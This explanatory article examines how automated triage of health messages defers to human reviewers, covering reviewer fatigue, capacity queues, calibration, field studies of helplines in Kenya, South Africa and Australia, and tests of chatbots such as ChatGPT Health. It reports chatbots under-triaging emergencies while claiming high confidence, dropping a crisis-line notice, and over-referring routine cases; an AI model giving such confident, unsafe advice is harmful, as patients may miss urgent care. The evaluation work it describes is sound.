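With separate confidence estimates, the system was about as accurate as the reviewer alone and needed human answers for 21% of the images. Learning to defer was more accurate, but it needed human answers for 48%. The experiment didn't count the reviewer's time against either method, so the result doesn't show which would be better for an overloaded helpdesk.

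Deferral can also make a system less fair than the classifier or the reviewer alone. In another experiment, a classifier looked for hate speech and offensive language in tweets. The rate at which it wrongly flagged harmless tweets was 22.6 percentage points higher for tweets in African-American English than for other tweets. The gap was 3 points for the simulated reviewer, but 44.9 points when the more confident of the two decided each tweet. Learning to defer did not reduce the gap by much.

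All these methods give each case to either the machine or the person, which wastes information if each has some that the other lacks. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) demonstrates this with an artificial task with four categories and two yes-or-no facts, where the machine gets one fact and the expert gets the other. If the two facts together determine the category, and all four categories are equally common, the machine and the expert can each be right only half the time. Choosing the better of the two for each case doesn't help much, but someone with both facts would always be right. In message triage, the program might have a woman's medical record while the nurse has only her text. Deferral would then work better if the nurse could see the record too.

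### Reviewers who tire

Reviewers get tired, but Madras and colleagues treat the human decision-maker as a fixed black box, and Mozannar and Sontag also assume that the expert's accuracy on a given kind of case never changes. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) cite a study in which 197 radiologists reading mammograms correctly identified 82.7% of healthy cases in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. Mou and colleagues also re-examined the answers of the online workers in the photograph task. Nine workers who had passed the attention checks were more than ten percentage points less accurate in the second half of the session.

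Their system learns how a reviewer's accuracy usually changes during a session and uses feedback on whether the reviewer's recent answers were right. This raised the accuracy of the whole system from 90.4% to 93.7% for the worker in their main tests whose accuracy fell most sharply. The gain was less than one percentage point for another worker, whose baseline was already 93.9%. Most of the benefit came from learning the usual pattern, since the system still reached 93.3% with the first worker when it received no feedback.

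The reviewers in these main tests were simulated from real accuracy curves, and in a test on chest X-rays the researchers exaggerated the fatigue to make differences between methods visible. When they replayed the real workers' answers to the photographs, they found similar gains, but with only 200 answers per worker, the smallest gain could have been due to chance. Mou and colleagues also warn that the system gives more cases to the classifier when the reviewer seems tired, which weakens human oversight if the classifier is wrong. A system that rarely defers to the reviewer also can't detect when the reviewer has recovered.

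In their model, the reviewer's accuracy depends on the time, but *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) makes it depend on how many cases the reviewer has already handled. Each deferral therefore affects the reviewer's accuracy on later cases. The system learns to send the reviewer the cases where a person helps most, within a set workload. It was more accurate than earlier methods at the same coverage, again with simulated reviewers. People can also improve with practice, as Jain and colleagues' raters did, so a rule that suited them in the first week may become out of date.

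### A thousand reviews a day

So far, the rule has charged a fixed price for each review, as if the service could buy as many as it liked. A helpdesk has a certain number of nurses. Suppose 10,000 messages arrive each day and the nurses can read 1,000. Every message they don't read gets a routine reply. The nurses make no mistakes, and the costs are still 100 for a missed emergency and 1 for a review. The classifier's probabilities are accurate and fall into four groups:

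| Chance of emergency | Messages a day | Emergencies among them | Expected cost of leaving one unread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 200 | 60 | 30 |
| 5% | 800 | 40 | 5 |
| 2% | 2,000 | 40 | 2 |
| 0.2% | 7,000 | 14 | 0.2 |

The cost rule picks the first three groups, or 3,000 messages, but the nurses can read only 1,000. They do best by ranking the messages by how much a review would save and reading from the top. They get through the 30% and 5% groups, find 100 emergencies and miss 54. The number of nurses now determines the cut-off, which rises from 1% to somewhere between 2% and 5%.

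If volume doubles and the mix stays the same, there are 400 messages at 30% and 1,600 at 5%. The nurses read all of the first group and 600 of the second, finding 150 of the day's 308 emergencies and missing 158. Missed emergencies almost triple because the nurses can still review only 1,000 messages. One more review would now save 5 instead of 2, which strengthens the case for hiring another nurse.

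The service might instead keep its old cut-off and send the nurses all 2,000 messages from the top two groups. They would fall behind by 1,000 messages a day. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for reviewing AI output within a fixed capacity, calculates the next day's backlog as

Q(tomorrow) = max(0, Q(today) + A − K),

where *A* is the review work that arrives during the day (not the cost *A* above) and *K* is the capacity. The average wait equals the backlog divided by the number of reviews completed per day. After a week, 7,000 messages would be waiting, and a new one would wait seven days if the nurses read them in order of arrival. The service would still be deferring every message above its cut-off, but a nurse who reads about a haemorrhage a week late can't do much about it.

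Reading the riskiest messages first would protect the 30% group, but the wait for the others would keep growing. Even if a service sends its nurses exactly 1,000 messages a day on average, a queue will build up, because busy days add to the backlog and nurses can't carry over unused time from quiet days. The service has to send somewhat fewer messages than its nurses can read.

Messages arrive all day, so a service can't wait until evening to rank them. It can get nearly the same effect with a threshold that changes with the length of the queue. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, worked out such a rule for social media. They cite Facebook's figures for spring 2023, when it had 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or 4 million posts per reviewer. They argue that with a fixed threshold, too many posts wait too long at busy times, while at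 quiet times reviewers miss mistakes they could have caught on posts outside the usual borderline range. Under their rule, a post goes to review if the expected harm of deciding automatically outweighs the delay that reviewing it would cause, which they estimate from the number of similar posts already waiting.

Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) derived the best threshold for deciding when a language model should defer to human experts in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*. In their experiments, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review, and 0.03 per round for each waiting question. If experts could always answer at once, Chow's rule would apply, and the system would defer whenever the model's chance of being right was below 0.75. But the experts complete a review in only 35% of rounds, so the threshold is at most 0.69, even with an empty queue. It falls as the queue grows because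 each new question delays later ones.

This model assigns the same penalty to every waiting question, which suits customer support better than triage, where an hour's wait can be critical in one case and irrelevant in another. *Operating Imperfect AI* (Wang and Rachev, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion and calls the changing penalty for using a review the "shadow price of capacity".

### When confidence is wrong

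Both the cost rule and the ranking need accurate probabilities, so a service has to check its classifier's calibration. The usual method is to sort cases with known answers into groups, or *bins*, by the classifier's confidence, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that were right. The *expected calibration error*, or ECE, combines the differences into one number. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of ways to estimate the uncertainty of reward models, uses this version:

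ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |share right in bin b − average confidence in bin b|,

where n_b is the number of cases in bin *b* and *n* is the total.

In another version of the earlier 1,000-message example, the classifier is right on 90% of the 600 messages it scores at 0.95, on 80% of the 300 at 0.80 and on 70% of the 100 at 0.60. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.04. No nurse will read the messages scored at 0.95, and the classifier makes 60 mistakes on them instead of the expected 30, even though the ECE seems small.

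A low ECE is even less reassuring for emergencies. If a message has a 2% chance of being an emergency and the classifier assigns it 0.5%, the error is only 0.015, but the cost rule would accept a message it should defer. Good calibration is also not enough. If 5% of messages are emergencies, a program that assigns every message a 5% chance is perfectly calibrated, but nurses can't use its scores to decide which messages to read first.

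Saketos and colleagues measured how misleading confidence can be by having small language models answer each question 20 times and using the share of matching answers as the confidence score. On school mathematics problems, the score worked well for the smaller of their two main models, which has 0.6 billion parameters. On multiple-choice medical questions, it was almost useless. When all 20 answers agreed, the smaller model was right only 68% of the time, and the larger one, with 4 billion parameters, was right 79% of the time. Below full agreement, accuracy hardly varied with the score. A deferral rule that used the scores uncorrected had 20 to 65 times the avoidable loss of their best method, which learned from the experts' answers how reliable each score was. These models are very small by current standards, so the percentages are weak evidence about the leading ones.

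The system gets expert feedback on an answer only if it defers the question. If a few answers at some confidence level happened to be right, the system could start accepting every answer at that level, and it would then get no more evidence to correct the mistake. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by using a cautiously low estimate of accuracy for any confidence level with few reviews, so the system keeps deferring until it has enough evidence.

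Calibration can also fail after a successful test because the messages change, which is called *distribution shift*. Suppose an outbreak triples the odds that a message is an emergency, while people describe emergencies and routine problems in the same words as before. A message that the classifier scores at 0.8% now has a true chance of about 2.4%. The score depends only on the text, so it is still 0.8%, and a rule with a 1% cut-off doesn't send the message to a person.

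In Wang and Rachev's model, the best response to a shift is to lower the risk threshold for sending cases to people until the developers can retrain the classifier, which may take hours to weeks. But this gives reviewers more cases when they may already be busy. Wang and Rachev prove that beyond a certain combination of volume and shift, no rule can maintain the safety standard without the queue growing endlessly. The service then needs more reviewers or a better classifier.

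### Too little data, or an unclear message

Researchers call uncertainty from a lack of data *epistemic* and uncertainty from an unclear case *aleatoric*. More labels reduce only the epistemic kind, because cases that give the classifier the same information can have different correct answers. If a service labelled ten thousand messages that said only "Pls help am worried", the classifier would learn what share of them were emergencies but still couldn't identify which ones.

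*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) discusses classifiers that are too simple for the pattern they have to learn, another problem that more labels don't fix. A more flexible classifier might solve it, but would usually need more data. The paper also distinguishes rejecting ambiguous cases from rejecting novel ones, which are unlike anything in the training data. A confidence threshold may not catch novel cases, because classifiers can be confidently wrong about them. A service can add a separate check that defers messages that differ too much from the training messages, such as those in a language the classifier has never seen.

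A committee of classifiers, like those in the job-loss experiment, can help tell the two kinds apart. Suppose five classifiers estimate the chance that a message is urgent at 0.50, 0.52, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.48. All five estimates are close to 0.50, so the message itself is probably unclear. If the estimates are 0.05, 0.95, 0.30, 0.80 and 0.40, the average is also 0.50, but the wide spread suggests that the training data included too few messages of this kind. *RewardUQ* covers this method for reward models, where a wide spread of scores can show developers which answers people should compare next. The spread is only a rough guide, since classifiers trained on the same data can all make the same mistake.

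A message on which the classifiers disagree is therefore worth labelling for training, while one that is unclear to all of them usually isn't, though both may still need a nurse. Lykouris and Weng assume that a human reviewer can determine the true answer when the classifier can't, because a person understands context missing from the classifier's features. But when a message is as vague as "Pls help am worried", the nurse can't determine it either until the woman tells her more.

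## Urgent messages and what triage misses

A service can learn from a missed emergency only if somebody notices it. Once a classifier accepts a message as routine, no one looks at it again unless the woman writes back or a staff member happens to check. Several studies have measured triage on real messages or realistic cases, but many of them were unlikely to detect a miss.

### Automatic replies in Kenya

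PROMPTS began sorting messages with a simpler program in 2018. In June 2022 it switched to TRIM-AI, which Zhang and colleagues had built as a replacement. Women often mix Swahili and English in one message. The old program ran everything through Google Translate first, although earlier research had found Google's translations from Swahili the least accurate of 26 languages. TRIM-AI works on the original wording. To build it, the researchers took a language model that already covered about 100 languages and trained it further on 939,819 unlabelled PROMPTS messages.

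They then trained it on messages that helpdesk agents had assigned to one of 58 "intents", such as bleeding or back pain, and kept a fifth of the 107,714 messages for testing. TRIM-AI reached a weighted F1 of 0.774, compared with 0.671 for the old program. Its weighted recall was 0.775. When every message has exactly one label, weighted recall is the same as accuracy, so TRIM-AI put more than one message in five in the wrong category.

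TRIM-AI's precision on messages about bleeding was 78%, compared with 60% for the old program. The paper reports recall only as an average over all intents, so the share of messages about bleeding that TRIM-AI missed is unknown.

TRIM-AI also ranks messages for the helpdesk. Experts gave each intent a risk score *r*, and the program weights these scores by the probabilities *p* that it assigns to the intents:

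risk = p₁ × r₁ + p₂ × r₂ + …

Suppose "headache" has a risk of 4 and "swelling" a risk of 8. If the program gives a message a 90% probability of being about a headache and a 10% probability of being about swelling, the message scores 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 8 = 4.4. Nothing else in the text affects the score. The program could therefore correctly classify both "I have a headache" and "headache since yesterday and now seeing spots" as being about headaches, score both 4.4, and miss the emergency in the second, where seeing spots is a warning sign of pre-eclampsia.

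In the field trial, the program decided whether to reply automatically based on its confidence in a message's intent, not on risk. If its confidence was above 75%, it sent the woman medically approved information on that topic. Every woman with the same intent received the same text, except that pregnant women and new mothers got separate versions. The program then asked whether this had answered her question. If she replied "Yes", it closed the case and removed it from the helpdesk's workload. If she gave any other reply or none, it alerted the helpdesk to follow up immediately.

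One clear strength of this design is that a woman who doesn't reply, perhaps because she is too ill, still ends up on a nurse's list. But the list leaves out a woman who feels reassured and answers "Yes", even if she is seeing spots and doesn't know they matter. Her safety depends heavily on the wording of the standard text, which should tell her to go to a clinic if her vision changes.

For two weeks, Zhang and colleagues randomly assigned 5,323 incoming messages to TRIM-AI or the old program and compared how often women answered "Yes". The main text gives results for five intents, chosen because TRIM-AI's lead was largest on them. The lead was 40 percentage points for jaundice in babies, 18 for babies' milestones, 11 for due dates and about 8 each for ultrasound scans and family planning. These leads average 17 points, and the abstract describes TRIM-AI as about 17% more accurate at predicting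 high-risk conditions. If the 17% comes from this average, it overstates the improvement, because the average covers only the five best results and most of those topics are not high-risk.

A "Yes" also measures satisfaction rather than clinical correctness. The researchers don't report following up with the women who gave that answer, so the trial could not have detected an emergency in a case that had been closed. It also had no group whose messages all went to nurses, so it can't show whether automatic replies were better or worse than human ones.

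The estimate that automation cut the helpdesk's workload by about 12% comes from a remark by a senior NGO official, not from the trial. Hamilton describes a much more automated service, in which software answers about 70% of the daily questions. As software answers more questions, women more often have to recognise for themselves that a reply was not good enough.

### Reports of mistreatment in South Africa

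South Africa's health department runs a helpdesk connected to MomConnect, its messaging service for pregnant women and mothers. Unlike PROMPTS, it had staff read every message. Researchers examined the 65,768 messages that reached its four full-time workers between October 2016 and July 2017, and graded the replies to a random sample of 481. About 81% of the replies were satisfactory, 17% were unsuitable or incomplete, and 2% were wrong. The median wait was four hours. Having a person read each message doesn't guarantee a good or quick answer, so it is a mistake to compare a classifier with a perfect helpdesk.

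The researchers also looked for one type of high-priority message, reports of mistreatment, by searching for keywords and reading the matches. They found 32 reports of mistreatment at health facilities and 39 of violence by partners or relatives. The median wait for a reply to a report about a facility was 13 hours, although the difference from the random sample could be due to chance with so few cases. In three cases, staff directed the woman back to the clinic where she had been mistreated.

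There were probably more such reports. The keywords were all in English, but only a third of the users had chosen to receive their messages in English. Nobody had read the whole collection to look for mistreatment, so the researchers couldn't calculate what share of the reports their search had found. Much larger systems can have the same problem. According to *Content of Patient Electronic Messages to Physicians in a Large Integrated System*, a program in one health system marked 359,144 of 4.7 million patient messages, or 7.6%, as emergent. That count doesn't show how many of the unmarked messages were emergencies.

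The South African researchers also trained a naive Bayes classifier on 53,232 messages to reproduce the labels that staff had given them, such as "question", "compliment" and "complaint". It labelled 85.4% of the remaining 12,536 messages correctly, but calling every message a question would have been correct for 82.4%. The classifier correctly withheld each of the less common labels from at least 98% of the messages without that label. The researchers considered this measure, called *specificity*, essential because false alarms would swamp the staff.

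High specificity is easy to achieve for a rare label, though. A program that never labelled a message as a complaint would have 100% specificity for complaints but find none. Even 98% specificity can produce many false alarms. Complaints made up about 0.5% of all messages, or roughly 70 in the test. If the classifier wrongly flagged 2% of the other messages, staff would have to search for those 70 among about 250 false alarms. The labels also didn't measure urgency, so the study supports sorting by topic more than it supports medical triage.

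### How many messages staff can leave unread

Lowres and colleagues (2020), in *Use of a Machine Learning Program to Correctly Triage Incoming Text Messaging*, studied a service in which staff would read only the messages that a program selected. They used 3,118 replies from Australian heart patients to automated texts that supported their recovery. Two cardiac health professionals sorted the replies by hand and judged that 22% needed staff attention, mainly because they contained health questions or administrative requests. Most of the rest were thanks or general remarks.

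The researchers compared several kinds of classifier and tried adding keywords that would always send a message to staff. For every 1,000 replies, of which about 220 needed attention, their results work out roughly as follows:

| Method | Replies staff read | Replies missed | Share of the 220 missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 105 | 134 | 61% |
| Neural network | 218 | 49 | 22% |
| Neural network with keywords | 267 | 32 | 14% |
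| All models combined, with keywords | 369 | 14 | 6.5% |

The paper reports a false-negative rate of only 1.43% for the combined version because it counts misses as a share of all replies. But about one in fifteen of the patients who needed an answer would not have got one. The combined version was still the best choice for a cautious service, since staff would have skipped 63% of the replies. Choosing by AUC would have led to a different decision, because adding keywords to the neural network lowered its AUC from 0.86 to 0.79 even though it reduced the number of misses.

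One of the replies that the neural network missed was "Just a query , I walk for 1/2 each day , is this sufficient?" That patient could probably wait. The study can't show what would happen to a patient who needed a quick answer, because only four of the 3,118 replies needed one within a day or two and none was urgent. The program found all four, but a program that missed a third of such messages would still do so about 20% of the time.

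In regular use, nobody would see the replies that the program set aside. Lowres and colleagues recommended carefully monitoring the high-risk categories on larger collections of replies before any service adopted the system. They also suggested that, in doubtful cases, the program could text patients to ask whether they wanted someone to contact them. Patients would then judge for themselves whether they needed help, as they do with the question at the end of a PROMPTS reply.

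### A test of clinical usefulness

Mobile WACh NEO, another Kenyan programme, also connects pregnant women and new mothers with nurses by text. In *Detecting Urgency in Multilingual Medical SMS in Kenya*, Ngao, Wang and colleagues (2022) had two nurses label 11,129 of the programme's messages by how soon a nurse should reply. They counted the 21.4% labelled "immediately" or "within 2 hours" as urgent. A model trained on these labels can predict urgency directly, whereas TRIM-AI has to infer it from the topic.

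The researchers set two standards for a classifier that would be useful in a clinic. The first was that a program used to spare nurses from reading some messages had to rule out at least 30% of them and still catch 95% of the urgent ones. Out of 1,000 messages, 214 of them urgent, it could flag up to 700 for the nurses as long as these included at least 203 of the urgent ones, which is a precision of 29%.

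The second standard was for a program that only decides which messages nurses read first. It had to flag at least 10% of the messages, and 95% of its flags had to be right. With 1,000 messages, the minimum would be 100 flags, 95 of them correct, for a recall of about 44%. Recall can be this low because nurses eventually read every message, so they still see the emergencies the program misses, but later.

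The best model had a precision of 50% and a recall of 45%. For every 1,000 messages, it would find 96 of the 214 urgent ones and raise about as many false alarms. Its recall just met the second standard, but half of its flags were wrong, and the standard allowed only one in twenty. The model failed both standards at every cut-off. Nurses would have had to read more than 70% of all messages to see 95% of the urgent ones.

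Many messages make no sense on their own. About 30% of those from participants had fewer than ten characters. In one example, a nurse asks whether a woman still has her headache and the woman answers "yeah", which counted as urgent. TRIM-AI classifies each message separately, so it cannot use the nurse's question to interpret the answer. Ngao and colleagues gave their model the nurse's previous message along with the new one, and trained it further on the programme's own texts. Together, these changes raised recall from 34% to 45%.

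These figures look much worse than TRIM-AI's, but recognising that a message is about bleeding is a different task from judging how soon it needs an answer. Ngao and colleagues also tested their model more strictly than most researchers do. If they had reported only that their additions raised recall by about a third, readers might have thought the model was ready for use.

### When two language models have to agree

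General-purpose language models can sort messages without thousands of labelled examples, and a service can compare the labels from two of them. Zhou and Li (2026) tested a simple version of this in *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries*. The system accepts a label if both models give it, and a person decides if the models disagree.

The test used 300 questions that patients had sent to a medical website. The four possible labels were self-care, a routine appointment, review by a clinician within 24 to 48 hours, and emergency care. Each model received written definitions of the labels and up to twelve worked examples. Only 26 of the questions were emergencies, even though the researchers had used keyword searches to find more of them.

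Of the five pairs of models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B were the most accurate on the questions where they agreed. They disagreed on 108 of the 300 questions (36.0%), and these went to a person. The system accepted the label they agreed on for the other 192, and that label was right 59.9% of the time. It therefore accepted a wrong label for about 77 questions, or about a quarter of the 300.

Zhou and Li assumed that the person would answer every deferred question correctly, and they call the result an upper limit. Even then, the whole system would have been right on only about 74% of the questions. Real clinicians would do less well, particularly because the models tend to disagree on unclear messages.

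Agreement was much more reliable for some labels than for others. When both models chose self-care, they were usually right, but when both chose review within 24 to 48 hours, they were right only about a quarter of the time. Zhou and Li suggest that a service might accept agreement on self-care, with audits, and have people check every message the models label urgent or an emergency. This follows the cost rule more closely than accepting every agreement would, because it accounts for the possible consequences of a mistake.

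The rule is weakest when both models miss an emergency. Llama recognised 11 of the 26 emergencies and Qwen recognised 15. Neither model ever rated an emergency lower than "review within 24 to 48 hours", so if both missed the same emergency, they gave it the same wrong label and the system accepted it. This could have happened with as many as 11 of the 26. If a clinician checked every message with that label, as Zhou and Li recommend, the clinician would find the mistake, though perhaps a day or two late.

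All six models in the study were small or cheap, so the percentages are weak evidence of what the strongest models of late 2026 could do. The reference labels are also uncertain. Claude Sonnet 4.5 proposed them and two researchers revised them, but no clinician made the final decisions, so some of the 77 mistakes may have been reasonable judgments.

### Chatbots that advise the patient directly

A person who asks a chatbot about chest pain gets an answer at once, and no nurse is waiting to take over if the chatbot is unsure. Deferral here means telling the person to see a doctor, and the developer may never learn of a missed emergency.

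In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested it within weeks in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They wrote 60 cases, and three physicians rated the urgency of each on a scale from A (stay at home) to D (go to the emergency department now), where C meant seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. The researchers ran every case in 16 versions, changing details such as the patient's race and whether someone had played down the symptoms, and collected 960 answers.

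ChatGPT Health chose a level below D in 33 of the 64 answers about emergencies, or 51.6%. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), the announcement by the researchers' own institution, accurately says that the tool under-triaged more than half of the cases that needed emergency care. However, the supplementary tables show that the 64 answers concern only two conditions, each described once with measurements such as blood tests and once without. The chatbot's advice was not urgent enough in 28 of 32 answers about a worsening asthma attack and 5 of 32 about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. In a separate set of textbook emergencies, which included strokes and severe allergic reactions, it sent the patient to the emergency department all 128 times.

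The asthma answers are still worrying. The patient had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using an inhaler four times, and in the version with measurements, the blood gases suggested that breathing was about to fail. ChatGPT Health identified the need for prompt treatment but advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, often citing the patient's ability to speak in full sentences.

It also told patients to see a doctor unnecessarily, in about 65% of answers where the right advice was to stay at home. In borderline cases, the recommendation shifted in 13% of answers when a remark played down the symptoms, compared with 3% without such a remark.

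The researchers also checked whether ChatGPT Health showed a crisis-line notice to people who described suicidal thoughts. In one case, the person had a method in mind. The notice appeared in all 16 answers when the message described only symptoms and history, but in none of the 16 when it also included vital signs and laboratory results, even though the person was in no less danger. A developer who tested only the shorter version would have concluded that the safeguard worked.

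### OpenAI's reply and a second test

OpenAI objected to the study's design. A spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was a "misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". In a statement to Medical Economics, the company said that the chatbot is meant for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, and that only a limited number of people had access to it. The study's prompts did require the chatbot to choose a letter even if it would normally ask for more information.

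Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, examined how much this mattered. They couldn't test ChatGPT Health, which was not available in Australia, so they gave the same cases to six other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They ran the basic version of each case twice on each model. In one condition, they copied the original prompt exactly. In another, they rewrote the case as a patient might write it and let the model answer freely, and two AI models then assigned each answer to a level from A to D. In a further condition, they used the patient's wording but required the model to answer with a single letter.

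The table shows how often the patient was told to go to the emergency department immediately. A range means the two AI judges disagreed. The ChatGPT Health results come from the first study and cover all 16 versions of each case.

| Case | ChatGPT Health | Six models, original prompt | Six models, patient's wording, free answer | Six models, patient's wording, one letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma with measurements | 3 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 7–8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
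| Asthma, symptoms only | 1 of 16 | 4 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis with measurements | 11 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 16 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 3–6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

The six models' under-triage rate was 17% with the original prompt, 50% when they answered freely and 21% when they answered with a single letter. A rate that changes this much with the format is a poor measure of how safe a model is. Every free answer that counted as a miss had been graded C ("within 24 to 48 hours"). On the symptoms-only cases, these answers typically told the patient to get medical help the same day. For suspected ketoacidosis, they also said to check blood sugar and ketones now, and to go to the emergency department if the values were high or the patient couldn't measure them. The judges graded this advice C because the four-point scale has no level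 between C and "now".

Across all 60 cases, 60% of the free answers made the next step depend on something the model didn't know. This supports OpenAI's argument that a single answer is not a full test, but it doesn't show that the conversation would have gone well, because no patient replied. Fraile Navarro and colleagues consider a test with scripted patient replies the most important missing experiment. They also acknowledge that their design can't fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how the judges scored it.

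The format doesn't explain everything. On the basic version of the asthma case with measurements, ChatGPT Health answered C, while all six other models, given the same prompt, answered D both times. One answer is weak evidence, but ChatGPT Health also chose C or lower in 13 of the 16 versions of that case. It may have been worse at this case than the other models. According to the first study's log, it ran on a smaller model, GPT-5 mini. The 51.6% is therefore a poor estimate of how often chatbots in general miss emergencies, but the asthma result is a good reason to test this product again.

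### Confident mistakes

Other tests found fewer missed emergencies. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested models on questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 gave advice that was not urgent enough in 4 of 50 high-risk answers, compared with 8 of 50 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 of 50 for Grok 4.1. These differences suggest that a service can't rely on results from a model other than the one it uses.

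*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots on 112 invented psychiatric cases. The chatbots underestimated the urgency of 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%). All their other mistakes were overestimates, and the chatbots that missed fewer emergencies tended to exaggerate the urgency of other cases more. Each message contained all the facts needed for the right decision, so the test didn't measure whether a chatbot would notice that something important was missing.

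The chatbots also had to rate their confidence, and they rated it high 95.6% of the time, including for all 23 missed emergencies. A rule that deferred only low-confidence answers would have sent none of the 23 to a clinician.

Sending cases to a clinician based on urgency would have worked better. The chatbots rated all 23 missed emergencies as needing assessment within 24 to 48 hours, so a clinician who checked every answer at that level or above would have seen them. But the chatbots also gave those levels to 80% of the cases that could have waited up to a week, so the clinician would also have had to check many people who didn't need to be seen that soon.

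## How far the labels can be trusted

A nurse can misjudge a deferred message. Many projects therefore have several people label each message and keep the majority answer, as AIDR-SMS did with its two-of-three rule. How much this helps depends on how accurate the labellers are and whether they tend to make the same mistakes.

### Two out of three

Suppose three people sort messages into urgent and routine. Each is right with probability *p*, and their mistakes are *independent*, which means that if one of them gets a message wrong, the other two are no more likely than usual to get it wrong. The majority is right when all three are right, which has a probability of p³, or when exactly two are. Any of the three could be the one who errs, so the probability of exactly two being right is 3p²(1 − p). Together,

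accuracy of the vote = p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

If three labellers work independently and each is right 80% of the time, their majority vote is right 89.6% of the time (0.512 + 0.384), which cuts the error rate roughly in half. If each is right 60% of the time, the vote is right 64.8% of the time (0.216 + 0.432), a gain of less than five percentage points for three times the work. At 50%, the vote is no more accurate than one labeller, and at 40% it is less accurate, at 35.2%.

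A service can save work by asking for a third opinion only when the first two differ. At 80% accuracy, the first two differ on 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of messages, so each label takes 2.32 readings on average instead of three, and the result is the same.

### When labellers make the same mistakes

Real votes often do worse than the formula predicts. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote with about 5.5 ratings per sentence was right 80.6% of the time. For five independent raters, the formula becomes

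p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p) + 10p³(1 − p)²,

which is about 0.90 when *p* is 0.751. Even three independent raters would have reached 84%. Some of the gap may come from the way the researchers counted, since the number of ratings varied and a tie counted as "inaccurate". But the main reason is probably that some sentences are hard for everyone.

Suppose, for example, that half the sentences are easy and each rater is right on 95% of them, while the other half are hard and each rater is right on 55%. Each rater is then right on 75% of all sentences. A majority vote of five raters is right on 99.9% of the easy sentences but only 59.3% of the hard ones, or 79.6% overall. Any two raters are both wrong on about 10% of all sentences, compared with 6% if their mistakes were independent. If the hard sentences were misleading, so that each rater was right on only 45% of them, a vote of five would be right on 41%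 of them, and a larger vote would do even worse.

Agreement between labellers is not the same as accuracy. Zhao and colleagues had three or five workers label tweets about job loss and measured their agreement with *Fleiss' kappa*, which is 0 when labellers agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.53 with three workers and 0.56 with five, a difference that could be due to chance, and they concluded that three were enough. But this kappa reflects how often pairs of workers agree, which has no reason to rise when more workers of the same kind take part. The result therefore doesn't show whether a vote of five is more accurate than a vote of three.

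### Estimating how reliable each labeller is

A majority vote gives a careful nurse and a careless volunteer equal weight. A service could weight their labels by accuracy, but measuring accuracy requires the correct answers, which the service is collecting labels to find. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, addressed this problem for medical records by estimating the correct answers and each observer's error rates together.

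Their model has two ingredients. One is how common each category is. The other is a table for each labeller, called a *confusion matrix*, with the probability that the labeller gives each answer when the truth is a particular category. A nurse might recognise 95% of routine messages but only 70% of urgent ones. The model assumes that, once the true category is fixed, the labellers' mistakes are independent. The probability that a message belongs to category *k* is then proportional to

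(how common *k* is) × (probability of the first labeller's answer if the truth is *k*) × (the same for the second labeller) × …

The calculation, which Dawid and Skene called "slow but sure", starts by treating the majority's answers as correct and measuring each labeller's error rates against them. It uses those rates to work out new probabilities for each message's category, then uses the probabilities to measure the error rates again. It repeats these two steps until the numbers stop changing.

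Suppose labellers A, B and C each sort the same 100 messages into urgent and routine. For simplicity, assume that the two types are equally common and that each labeller is equally accurate on both.

| Votes | Messages | Majority vote accepts | Dawid–Skene accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 47 | the shared answer | the shared answer |
| A differs from B and C | 11 | B and C | A |
| B differs from A and C | 21 | A and C | A and C |
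| C differs from A and B | 21 | A and B | A and B |

A agrees with the majority on 89 messages, and B and C on 79 each, so their estimated accuracies start at 0.89 and 0.79. When A stands alone, the weight for A being right is 0.89 × 0.21 × 0.21 and the weight for A being wrong is 0.11 × 0.79 × 0.79, which gives A a 36% chance of being right. The majority vote had treated that chance as zero, so the estimates for B and C now fall. A's chance rises to 46% in the next round and keeps rising slowly. The estimated accuracies settle at 0.95 for A and 0.70 for B and C, which match the counts in the table exactly. A is then 78% likely to be right on each of the 11 messages where A stands alone. If the assumptions hold, the new answers are 95% accurate, compared with 89% for the majority vote.

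The counts are equally consistent with A being right 5% of the time and B and C 30%. The method produces the other solution because it starts from the majority vote, which amounts to assuming that most labellers are usually right.

That assumption is dangerous when most labellers share an error. Suppose B and C learned from the same faulty guide and always give the same answer, which is right 80% of the time. A is still right 95% of the time. Because B and C never disagree, the model estimates that they are both 100% accurate and that A is only 77% accurate, which is the share of messages on which A agrees with them. Hiring more people trained with the same guide would make the result look more certain. To find the error, the service needs evidence other than the labels, such as a clinic's record of what was wrong with the woman.

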